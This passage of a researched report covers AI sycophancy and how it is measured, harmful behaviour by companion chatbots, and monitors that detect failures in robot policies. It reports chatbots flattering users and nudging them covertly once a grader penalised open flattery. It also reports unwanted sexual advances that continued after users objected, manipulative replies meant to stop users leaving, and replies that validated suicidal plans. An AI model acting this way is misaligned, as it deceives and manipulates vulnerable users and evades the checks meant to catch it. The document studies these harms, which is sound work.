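The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how likely this is in a real product. It had no human users, and the team concedes that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. User feedback was also the main reward, whereas OpenAI combined it with other signals that counteracted its effect.

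### What OpenAI changed

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- revise training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- treat problems with personality, honesty and reliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early;
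- publish the known limitations of each update;
- offer users a choice of personalities.

The clearest evidence of a change came in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where a lower score is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic answers from the standard model were less common than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so it is unknown how many sycophantic answers remained.

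A commentary on the release, *GPT-5s Are Alive*, calls less blatant flattery an improvement but raises the concern that training against a sycophancy score will eventually teach models to flatter in ways nobody notices. The booking model's switch from lying to nudging shows that this can happen. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, its figures would leave out any flattery that the grader missed.

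Evidence on blocked releases is weaker. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release, because automated monitoring had found more flagged content. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, though OpenAI introduced them mainly because of the model's hacking abilities. Neither case shows OpenAI holding back a model because it was too flattering.

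OpenAI kept its promise about limitations only briefly in its release notes. It listed known problems with a voice update in June 2025, but its note for a February 2026 update that changed ChatGPT's tone describes only improvements. The notes from May 2025 to August 2026 do not mention early testing by volunteers, although OpenAI could have arranged it without announcing it there. OpenAI did give users a choice of personalities and a setting for warmth.

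Commercial pressure also returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

Sycophancy tests now cover several behaviours. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a maths or medical question for a wrong one when it meets increasingly forceful objections. A test by Ethan Perez and colleagues checks whether a model sides with a person who has stated their beliefs. ELEPHANT checks whether a model giving personal advice validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's assumptions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly and how often a model changes position under sustained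 pressure.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) ran the first three tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage of training. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic after learning from example answers to follow instructions, and again at the end of training.

| Model | SycEval | Perez | ELEPHANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 53.4% → 42.6% | 91.8% → 91.7% | 76.6% → 74.5% |
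| OLMo 3 7B | 60.5% → 67.9% | 79.6% → 93.5% | 83.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% → 45.7% | 84.8% → 93.5% | 74.5% → 74.0% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before the models learned from comparisons between preferred and rejected answers, the stage researchers usually blame. That stage raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy appears even earlier, in base models, which have learned only to predict text. Yang and colleagues found that base models scored high on all three tests. But in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of open models and found that base models seldom dropped an answer when a user objected, while every version with further training did drop answers. Base models often fail to hold a coherent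 conversation, so the result may depend on how researchers prompt them and which answers the researchers discard.

Both studies are consistent with OpenAI's explanation of the April update. GPT-4o could have been somewhat sycophantic already, and the thumbs signal could have made it much more so. But the studies suggest that removing the signal would not have removed the sycophancy.

Results for commercial models depend heavily on the test. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a March 2026 study in Science in which 11 models, including GPT-5, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When Reddit users had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single flattering exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet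 they preferred the flattering models.

Evidence on newer versions of ChatGPT is more favourable but less direct. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that the research group Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for the August 2026 version, states that 96.1% of the model's messages in simulated long conversations complied with OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance. The figure for the model it replaced was 98.9%, a difference OpenAI did not consider statistically significant. The report has no separate section on sycophancy.

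An informal test from September 2026, described in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, suggests that some mirroring remains. A journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. When the journalist claimed the opposite in a new conversation, the reply began "Broadly, yes". One pair of answers is weak evidence, especially as the second claim may have better support. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report, describes a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had faded but sycophancy had grown.

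The tests themselves need checking. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that SycEval changes the timing and the strength of its objections together, so a tester cannot tell which one made the model change its answer. Phrasing an idea as a question can also produce a very different score from asserting it. Most tests use a language model to judge the responses, often without anyone comparing its judgments with people's.

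### Where warmth ends

Some users felt the less sycophantic GPT-5 was a loss and called it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Estimates of their number range from about 100,000 to several hundred thousand. Fortune (2026) quotes one user who wrote that other models only said "I love you", whereas GPT-4o "made me feel it". Altman, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, acknowledged that some users loved the model and that it had harmed others.

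The same warm phrase can be kind in one conversation and misleading in another, so a developer cannot just remove them all. "That sounds really hard" is a reasonable reply to someone whose father has died, but it is less helpful as the whole reply to someone who describes bullying a colleague and feels hurt by the complaint. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) argues that developers must decide what counts as sycophancy before they try to detect it. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a model can validate a person without changing its judgement of the facts.

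On that view, a model could be as warm as users like if its judgement stayed the same, but warmth and judgement may be hard to separate in practice. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a Nature article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher whose title states that training models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people associated an excited manner, but not obsequiousness, with good qualities. It also found that ratings of sycophancy and empathy overlapped. Making a model more empathetic could therefore make it more sycophantic.

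Experimenters can vary a chatbot's agreement without varying its warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared several chatbots that had the same instructions on tone and differed only in whether they supported a user's views, questioned them or stayed neutral. A developer could use the same method to test whether users would accept a friendly model that disagreed with them.

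ELEPHANT includes another test that avoids judging tone. It takes 1,591 accounts of personal conflicts and retells each from the other person's side. The model sees one version at a time and answers only whether the narrator was in the wrong. If it clears both narrators, that counts as sycophancy. The weakness is that people leave out facts that make them look bad, so even an impartial reader might clear both narrators.

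## Companion apps that made sexual advances and resisted goodbyes

OpenAI had to decide how warm ChatGPT should be. Customers of companion apps pay for warmth, but some users have complained of unwanted sexual advances. Many of these complaints concern Replika, an app from the American company Luka that gives each user a single customisable companion.

### Complaints about Replika

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) searched Replika's Google Play Store reviews for reports of unwanted sexual behaviour. The Drexel University team began with 154,315 English reviews from September 2017 to October 2023. They dropped very short and very long reviews, then used tone-classifying software to pick out 35,105 negative ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, marked 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. Human readers rejected 240 of them, leaving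 800.

The researchers then sorted the 800 by what had happened. A review could fit more than one category.

| What reviewers described | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirting followed by an offer of a paid subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Failure of downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings | 85 | 10.6% |
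| Advances very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting specifically to prevent flirting, and reported that Replika flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers identified themselves as minors.

The study shows that hundreds of people reported similar advances from Replika, but it doesn't show how many people experienced them. The 800 complaints make up about 0.5% of the reviews collected, but this isn't the rate at which Replika made advances, because most users never write a review and people who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain. The screening also missed some complaints, because the human readers checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged.

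The timing of the complaints says more about their cause. Some date from the app's first year, but the share of reviews that contained them rose after Luka adopted more capable text-generating models in 2020. It surged around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, including erotic ones from female avatars. It peaked at 2.97% that December, when male avatars began sending them too. (The paper's text dates the peak to December 2023, after its data end, but its timeline points to 2022.)

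In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. Startup Daily reported that the company faced a fine of US$21.5 million if it refused. It also reported that within days, users around the world noticed that erotic role-play had disappeared. Complaints of harassment then fell sharply, but other customers were furious. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes people who considered themselves married to their chatbots and posted screenshots of the chatbots rebuffing them.

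### Six ways to resist a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what companion apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was more than half among some of the longest conversations.

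The researchers then tested six of the most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four rounds of casual messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to farewells from each app, and two coders independently judged whether each reply was manipulative and which tactics it used. They agreed almost every time. The percentages below are shares of the manipulative replies, some of which used more than one tactic:

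- **Premature exit (34%).** The chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
- **Emotional neglect (21%).** It implies that leaving will hurt it.
- **Pressure to respond (20%).** It demands an answer to a question.
- **Fear of missing out (16%).** It hints at something the user will miss.
- **Restraint (13%).** It describes holding the user back or refusing permission to go.
- **Ignoring the goodbye (3%).** It carries on as if the user had not sent one.

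On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies to farewells were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellbeing app, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%. The abstract refers to 1,200 "real farewells", although GPT-4o played the user.

The coders judged only the reply to each goodbye, so the audit cannot show whether the chatbots became clingy when the user tried to leave or had been equally clingy throughout.

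### What the replies did to people

De Freitas and colleagues tested how manipulative replies affect people by having 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies copied from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the manipulative replies or a plainer neutral one, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

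| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 s | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 s | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Restraint | 63 s | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 s | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Premature exit | 43 s | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 s | 0.93 | 70.0 |

The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14-fold. This figure is so large partly because people sent an average of only about a quarter of a message after a neutral goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas the others gave people something to answer. A comparison with a friendly goodbye that included an ordinary question would have shown how much of the effect came from manipulation.

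Curiosity explained much of the effect of "before you go, I want to say one more thing", and anger helped to explain the extra messages people sent after each of the five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had answered the chatbot. In about three-quarters, the participant said again that they were leaving, and 43% of participants answered politely. After the chatbot "grabbed" one person's arm, they offered to come back after eight in the evening. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the curiosity hook worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

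That hook kept people chatting longest. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not significantly increase their intention to quit, warn others or blame the company. A company that tracked only usage and complaints would therefore see a reason to keep it.

### Designed or emergent

Neither study had access to the apps' internal instructions or training data. There are at least five plausible causes, and more than one may apply to the same app:

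| Possible cause | How it could work | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Fiction and chat logs contain flirting and reluctant partings, which the model imitates | The underlying model behaves the same way without the app's system prompt |
| The user's own role-play | Romantic messages make more romance likely | The behaviour disappears on new accounts with neutral messages |
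| Learning from ratings | Some users reward the behaviour, and training spreads it to everyone | A copy trained without the ratings does it less |
| Prompts written for retention | Standing instructions tell the model to keep people talking | The text of the prompt, or a change when the company edits it |
| Paid romantic features | The app uses flirting or photos to sell subscriptions | The behaviour clusters around payment screens and stops when the company removes the feature |

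Users' own role-play cannot explain all of this behaviour. The farewell audit used new accounts or fresh conversations, and GPT-4o kept to casual topics. One Replika reviewer reported being offered blurred lingerie pictures at the seventh message.

Other users' role-play may still explain some of this behaviour. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users can write the characters on such platforms. If one user described a character as a possessive boyfriend and it then seized another user's arm, it would be following its description, and the user who wrote it would have designed the behaviour.

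Training text probably contributes, because language models learn from it what a reluctant goodbye sounds like. Flourish scored zero, so a companion app can let people leave. The reason for its score is unclear because Flourish differed from the other apps in several ways. It focused on mental health, was run as a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time.

Users' ratings are a plausible cause of Replika's sexual advances. Eugenia Kuyda, chief executive of Replika's developer, Luka, wrote on Reddit that by August 2021 the app was using its own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned on users' feedback. If 30 users upvoted a flirtatious line and 10 downvoted it, the line would gain 20 votes overall, and training would make it more common for everyone, including the 10 who objected. This would explain why some reviewers found that downvoting made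 no difference, but only Luka could check whether this happened.

The evidence is stronger for paid features, because somebody had to build the blurred photo and its payment screen, whereas a language model can produce a flirtatious sentence that nobody planned. Namvarpour and colleagues also found Replika advertisements from the summer of 2024 that promoted flirting, role-play and provocative selfies. Complaints rose when erotic selfies arrived and fell when Luka restricted sexual features. Together, this evidence suggests that Replika's sexual behaviour was partly designed.

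Sexual advances towards users who had said no, or who had chosen a sibling relationship with the companion, are harder to explain as deliberate design, because they overrode the app's own controls. They look like an unintended result of an intended feature. To show that they were also emergent, someone would have to rule out a prompt that told the model to flirt.

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish why the apps resisted goodbyes. A company could also select for clinginess unintentionally, as it could for flattery, by keeping whichever version had the longest conversations. The clingy replies would then be emergent, even though the company's choice of measure favoured them.

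### What the apps' screens reveal

Outsiders can inspect an app's buttons and menus more easily than its model. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) inspected those of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The team, led from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, recorded themselves following a script in each app as a new user, an established free user and a subscriber. Two researchers independently marked each recording from the last two stages, then compared notes.

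Annotators counted 276 dark patterns, which are interface features that benefit the company at the user's expense. 87 hid or distorted information, 100 skewed the user's choices and 89 fitted neither group. A typical example was a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny cross for declining. The annotators disagreed about 23 of the patterns, often over where ordinary marketing ends. The total also depends on how many screens an app has, so it measures variety better than severity.

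When the researchers wrote that they would unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky asked, "Why would you do that?" These were single messages, but they resemble the replies in the farewell audit.

Rauh and colleagues define a dark pattern by its effect, regardless of the designer's intent. The AI Accountability Lab's policy briefing, *AI Companions* (2026), goes further and treats the inclusion of known manipulative features as sufficient evidence of intent. That inference is reasonable for a payment screen, which someone has to lay out, but weaker for a sentence generated by a language model, because perhaps no one chose the wording.

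The companies have said little to settle the matter. Neither the Replika study nor the farewell study includes a company's reply to its findings. Startup Daily noted in 2023 that neither Replika nor Luka had responded to the Italian order or to reports of the missing features. Kitco reported that Character.AI had removed pornographic content, but after the story was published, a Character.AI spokesperson said the company had never supported such content.

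According to the AI Accountability Lab, none of the five apps it examined discloses which language models it uses or how many. In 2023, Replika stated in its terms that it hosted and trained its own models, but by March 2026 the terms referred to models from other providers. Outsiders also cannot see the system prompts, the ratings used in training or the results of the companies' tests on users. OpenAI, by contrast, published an account of how its update came to flatter people.

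### Scripted users and fixed test sets

Outside researchers therefore have to study the apps' output. Reviews can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but only after the harm has happened. Tests with scripted users have the same limit as tests that put scripted questions to talking toys. Four rounds of small talk cannot show how a chatbot responds to a goodbye after six months of use.

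A fixed test set makes models easier to compare because each one receives the same messages. Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) built one, *INTIMA*, from 53 detailed Reddit posts about emotional experiences with AI companions. They identified recurring behaviours, such as naming the chatbot, grieving or declaring love, and had three language models each write four test messages for each of 31 of these behaviours. They dropped four poor messages, leaving 368.

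The researchers label each answer by whether it reinforces companionship, maintains a boundary or does neither. In one test message, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Google's Gemma-3 answered that this meant "so much" to it, but added that it did not experience things as humans do. Claude thanked the user and encouraged them to nurture their human relationships. Reinforcing behaviour was much more common than boundary-setting in all four models tested.

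INTIMA tests models, not the companion apps that companies build on them, so it would not detect a retention prompt or a paid photo feature. Because each test is a single message, it also cannot show whether an advance continues after the user has refused.

### Inferring a response policy from transcripts

Real transcripts avoid some of these limits. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1 to estimate each chatbot's response policy, the probability of each kind of reply given what the user has just said.

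They used inverse reinforcement learning. Instead of training a system to earn a chosen reward, this method starts with the system's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it:

1. **Label the messages.** A language model assigns each user message to one of five states: distress about outside events, inner distress, seeking help, expressing a belief, or none of these. It assigns each reply to one of seven actions, such as giving advice, asking a follow-up question or agreeing with a belief.
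2. **Count what comes next.** For each state s and action a, the researchers count how often each state follows. This estimates how a reply affects the user's next message.
3. **Propose a reward.** Each of the 35 combinations of state and action gets a number, R(s, a).
4. **Calculate long-run values.** The value Q(s, a) combines the immediate reward with the rewards expected later in the conversation.
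5. **Turn values into probabilities.** The chance of action a in state s is e^Q(s, a) divided by the sum of e^Q(s, b) over all seven actions b.
6. **Adjust the reward.** The program changes R until the resulting policy fits the transcripts as well as possible.
7. **Repeat with resampled conversations.** If the result changes greatly from one sample to the next, it is unreliable.

Suppose only three actions were possible, and their values for a distressed user were 2 for advice, 1 for a question and 0 for agreement. The policy would give advice 67% of the time, ask a question 24% and agree 9%.

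When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1's probability of giving advice was 25 percentage points higher than Character.AI's and 30 points higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its transcripts covered 112 different characters. Over four weeks of repeated use, GPT-4.1's probability of asking a follow-up question about inner distress fell by about eight points a week, and it set boundaries or referred people elsewhere more often.

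The comparison between platforms is rough, because users donated the Replika and Character.AI transcripts, while the GPT-4.1 conversations came from a controlled study. Overall, the inverse method predicted unseen conversations about as well as counting how often each reply followed each state, although it did better in rare states.

Chu and colleagues say their estimates show how the systems respond, not why, and the reward they inferred is not the one a company used in training. Their analysis would also have missed sexual advances and resistance to goodbyes, because it has no category for either and they removed role-play that was disconnected from the user's real identity. Another team could add those categories, but would need enough donated transcripts containing such behaviour.

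### Replies across a suicidal crisis

Scripted users can also test situations that would be too dangerous for real users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared six products, with Character.AI tested as three different characters. A language model played six people, from a teenager to an elderly widow, at two stages of a suicidal crisis: ideation (suicidal thoughts but no plan) and planning (a method or a time in mind). The researchers ran each combination of chatbot, person and stage ten times, giving 960 conversations of 20 turns.

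GPT-5.4 checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopelessness or helping with a plan, and seven protective ones, such as referring the person to help. It could flag one reply for several harmful behaviours.

| System | Conversations with at least five harmful flags | Average harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 17.4 |
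| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Even Claude Sonnet 5 received at least one harmful flag in 46.7% of conversations. Replika averaged 6.0 flags at the ideation stage of the crisis and 18.0 at the planning stage. The "Best Friend" character's average also rose, from 10.6 to 21.2, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still reached five harmful flags in almost as many.

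The gap between the safest and least safe systems is large, but the exact figures depend on one judge. Six experts reviewed the behaviour definitions but not the judge's decisions on individual replies. The judge may also be more sensitive when a user mentions a plan outright, which could inflate the rise between stages. The simulated people all came from Singaporean settings, and the conversations date from around mid-2026, so later updates may have changed the apps.

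Liao and colleagues could not determine whether prompts, training or product design caused the failures. However, their three Character.AI characters all used the same default model, and the supportive friend and the bully had failure rates within two percentage points of each other despite their different descriptions. The main cause is therefore more likely to be something the characters share, such as the model or the company's own instructions and filters, than their individual descriptions.

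## Detecting failure in a learned robot while it runs

A robot's developers can read the activity inside its controller and use it to raise an alarm while the robot is still working, whereas outside researchers testing a companion app can see only its replies. Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models, which are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such policies had success rates of 80–90% on tasks from their training but only 30–60% on new ones.

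### Reading a policy's internal activity

At each step, the policy turns the images, the instruction and the robot's current position into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. It then converts the last list into a short plan of movements. Gu and colleagues' monitor, also called SAFE, uses that last list to estimate whether the current attempt will fail.

The idea came from plotting these numbers for a simulated policy. Failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region of the plot. One run entered that region only after the robot dropped a pot.

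Gu and colleagues trained SAFE on complete runs labelled only as successes or failures, so nobody had to mark the moment when a run went wrong. For tests on a real Franka arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. They kept three of the tasks out of the training data to test SAFE on new ones.

The simpler of SAFE's two versions uses a small neural network to give each step a number between 0 and 1, then adds these numbers up. Training pushes the numbers up throughout failed runs and down throughout successful ones. Suppose each step gets 0.02 for the first 60 steps, then 0.5 after the robot drops something. The total score is 1.2 at step 60 and 6.2 at step 70. The second version has a memory of earlier steps and produces a single score between 0 and 1.

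The researchers measured accuracy as how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. On the real arm, the simpler version reached 86.8% on familiar tasks and 64.2% on new ones. It added less than a millisecond to each step. It raised alarms after the arm froze or an object slipped from the gripper.

In one simulated test, the SAFE monitor flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so it may have been responding to a difficult starting scene rather than a mistake.

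### Setting the alarm threshold

SAFE raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Gu and colleagues set it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past successful runs to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Suppose a developer has 99 successful runs that the monitor did not train on, and wants at most 5% of successful runs to trigger an alarm:

1. Take the highest score that each run reached.
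2. Sort the 99 scores from lowest to highest.
3. Add one to the number of runs and multiply by 95%, which gives 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Use the 95th score as the threshold.

If the next successful run, the hundredth, resembles the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

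SAFE's threshold varies during a run. At each step, it is the average score of successful runs plus a margin that depends on how far their scores rise above that average.

The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the developer might have collected. For a particular set, the true rate will usually lie between about 2% and 10%. A 5% target requires at least 19 runs. With only ten, the best available threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and a new successful run has a one-in-11 chance of exceeding it. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for the extra run, so it treats its false-alarm rate as approximate.

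Conformal prediction also doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, and its limit on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists several things that break this assumption on working robots, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the machine. When Gu and colleagues broke the assumption by applying thresholds set on familiar tasks to new ones, false alarms exceeded the target in three of their five sets of tests.

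### Monitors that need no recorded failures

Collecting examples of failure can be slow and dangerous, and a robot may later fail in a way that nobody recorded. FAIL-Detect, from the Toyota Research Institute, learns only from successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of scoring how unfamiliar a situation is. The most consistent method uses a neural network f that learns to turn observations from successful runs into random noise centred on zero. The score for a new observation O is the squared length of O + f(O). Unfamiliar observations tend to land further from zero than familiar ones, so they get higher scores.

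The team tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a real robot with two Franka arms. The real robot had to fold a towel twice and push it to the corner of a table, or lift a fallen cup and wipe up the spill. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use the scoring method that did best in each setting, so a developer who had to pick one beforehand would probably do worse.

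A robot can still succeed in an unfamiliar situation. When the researchers crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or used a green towel for the spill, some scoring methods flagged nearly every run, including successes. Thresholds based on successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but a developer would have to collect new successful runs whenever the conditions changed.

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor called Sentinel that combines two checks. The first compares successive plans. If a policy plans 16 movements, carries out eight and then plans another 16, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same moments as the first eight of the new one, so they should agree. But a policy with two good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or the right, may choose between them at random.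 Sentinel therefore draws many possible plans each time and compares the full range of old plans with that of the new ones. It adds up the differences over the run and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs.

Comparing plans catches erratic movement but often misses a robot that stands still or confidently puts an object in the wrong place. To catch these failures, Sentinel also sends the video so far, the task, the elapsed time and the time limit to a vision-language model, which judges whether the robot is failing. In simulated tests where most failures were of this kind, comparing plans alone caught 44% of failures, and the two checks together caught 93%.

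On a real mobile robot that had to push a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. With only ten failures tested, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%. The threshold for comparing plans came from only ten successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate.

| | SAFE | FAIL-Detect | Sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs needed | Successes and failures | Successes | Successes |
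| Real-robot tasks | 13 tasks with one arm | Towel folding and spill cleaning with two arms | Pushing a chair |
| Detection on the real robot | Failure scored above success 86.8% of the time on familiar tasks, 64.2% on new ones | Balanced accuracy of about 74% | 10 of 10 failures |
| False alarms | Above target in 3 of 5 sets of tests | Nearly every success in some changed conditions | 1 in 10 successes |
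| Timing of alarms | Often before a person would have stepped in, in simulation | Usually before a successful run would have finished | 9.6 s into the run on average |
| Added computing time | Under 1 ms per step | About 0.04 s per step | 1.45 s per step to compare plans, 14 s per reply from GPT-4o |

### Side-by-side tests in 2026

The three monitors' original tests used different robots and measures, so their results are hard to compare. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, FAIL-Detect and Sentinel's plan comparison on one policy, π0.5. It also introduced a simpler monitor, the progress probe, which learns only from successful runs and uses a weighted sum of the policy's internal numbers to estimate how much of the task remains. If a typical run takes 20 seconds, half the task should remain after 10 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 80%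 remains, the robot is 30 percentage points behind. The monitor raises an alarm when the lag is large enough.

The table shows the share of simulated failures that four monitors had detected by each point in a run, with false alarms held at 5%. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that estimates progress from video.

| | Halfway | Three-quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 19% | 54% | 64% |
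| SAFE, simpler version | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, version with memory | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, after extra training on these tasks | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Even the best monitor missed almost a quarter of the failures, and none had caught two-fifths by halfway.

On a real arm, the progress probe recognised failure best in tasks left out of its training. It gave moments after a failure a higher score than healthy moments 81% of the time, compared with 69% for FAIL-Detect, 60% for the simpler version of SAFE and 46% for comparing plans. The ranking on familiar tasks is less certain. The paper reports 78% for the probe and 69% for FAIL-Detect, but averaging the published scores for the six tasks gives 72% and 76%. There were only 20 runs per task. The probe did worse than guessing when the robot poured coffee beans, perhaps because a few spilt beans barely change the image.

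Comparing plans can take much less computation than it does in Sentinel. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) compares each plan with the next and smooths the result over time, so that a single change of plan doesn't trigger an alarm. It also measures how far the policy's internal activity is from its training data. On six real tasks, the two checks worked well in different cases, and using both was more reliable than using either alone. Methods that drew 32 plans per step were too slow to run live, so the team tested them on recordings.

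In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make SAFE more reliable in new conditions by adding data from runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. They measured F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. Flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, so the first result was still poor.

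All these monitors depend on how someone has defined success. For example, if a developer counted every run without a registered bump as a success, the robot vacuum that drove backwards would produce hundreds of "successful" runs, and a monitor based on them would classify reversing into furniture as normal.

### Limits on current, tilt, repetition and time

Hand-written checks need no training, and a developer can work out in advance what each will catch:

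| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Motor current above a limit | A jammed wheel or a gripper squeezing too hard | A broken gear that lets the motor spin freely |
| Tilt above a limit | A robot climbing an obstacle or starting to tip over | Any mistake on a level floor |
| Repeated action without success | A robot that keeps trying to dock | A harmful action that happens once |
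| Time limit | A frozen arm or endless attempts to grasp | A quick mistake, such as delivering the wrong object |

Time limits can look better in tests than they are in use. In many simulators, a run ends when the robot succeeds or reaches a fixed limit, so every failure lasts longer than every success. Elapsed time alone would separate the two perfectly, but only after the successful runs had finished. Gu and colleagues corrected for this in their simulated tests by comparing runs of the same task at the same moment.

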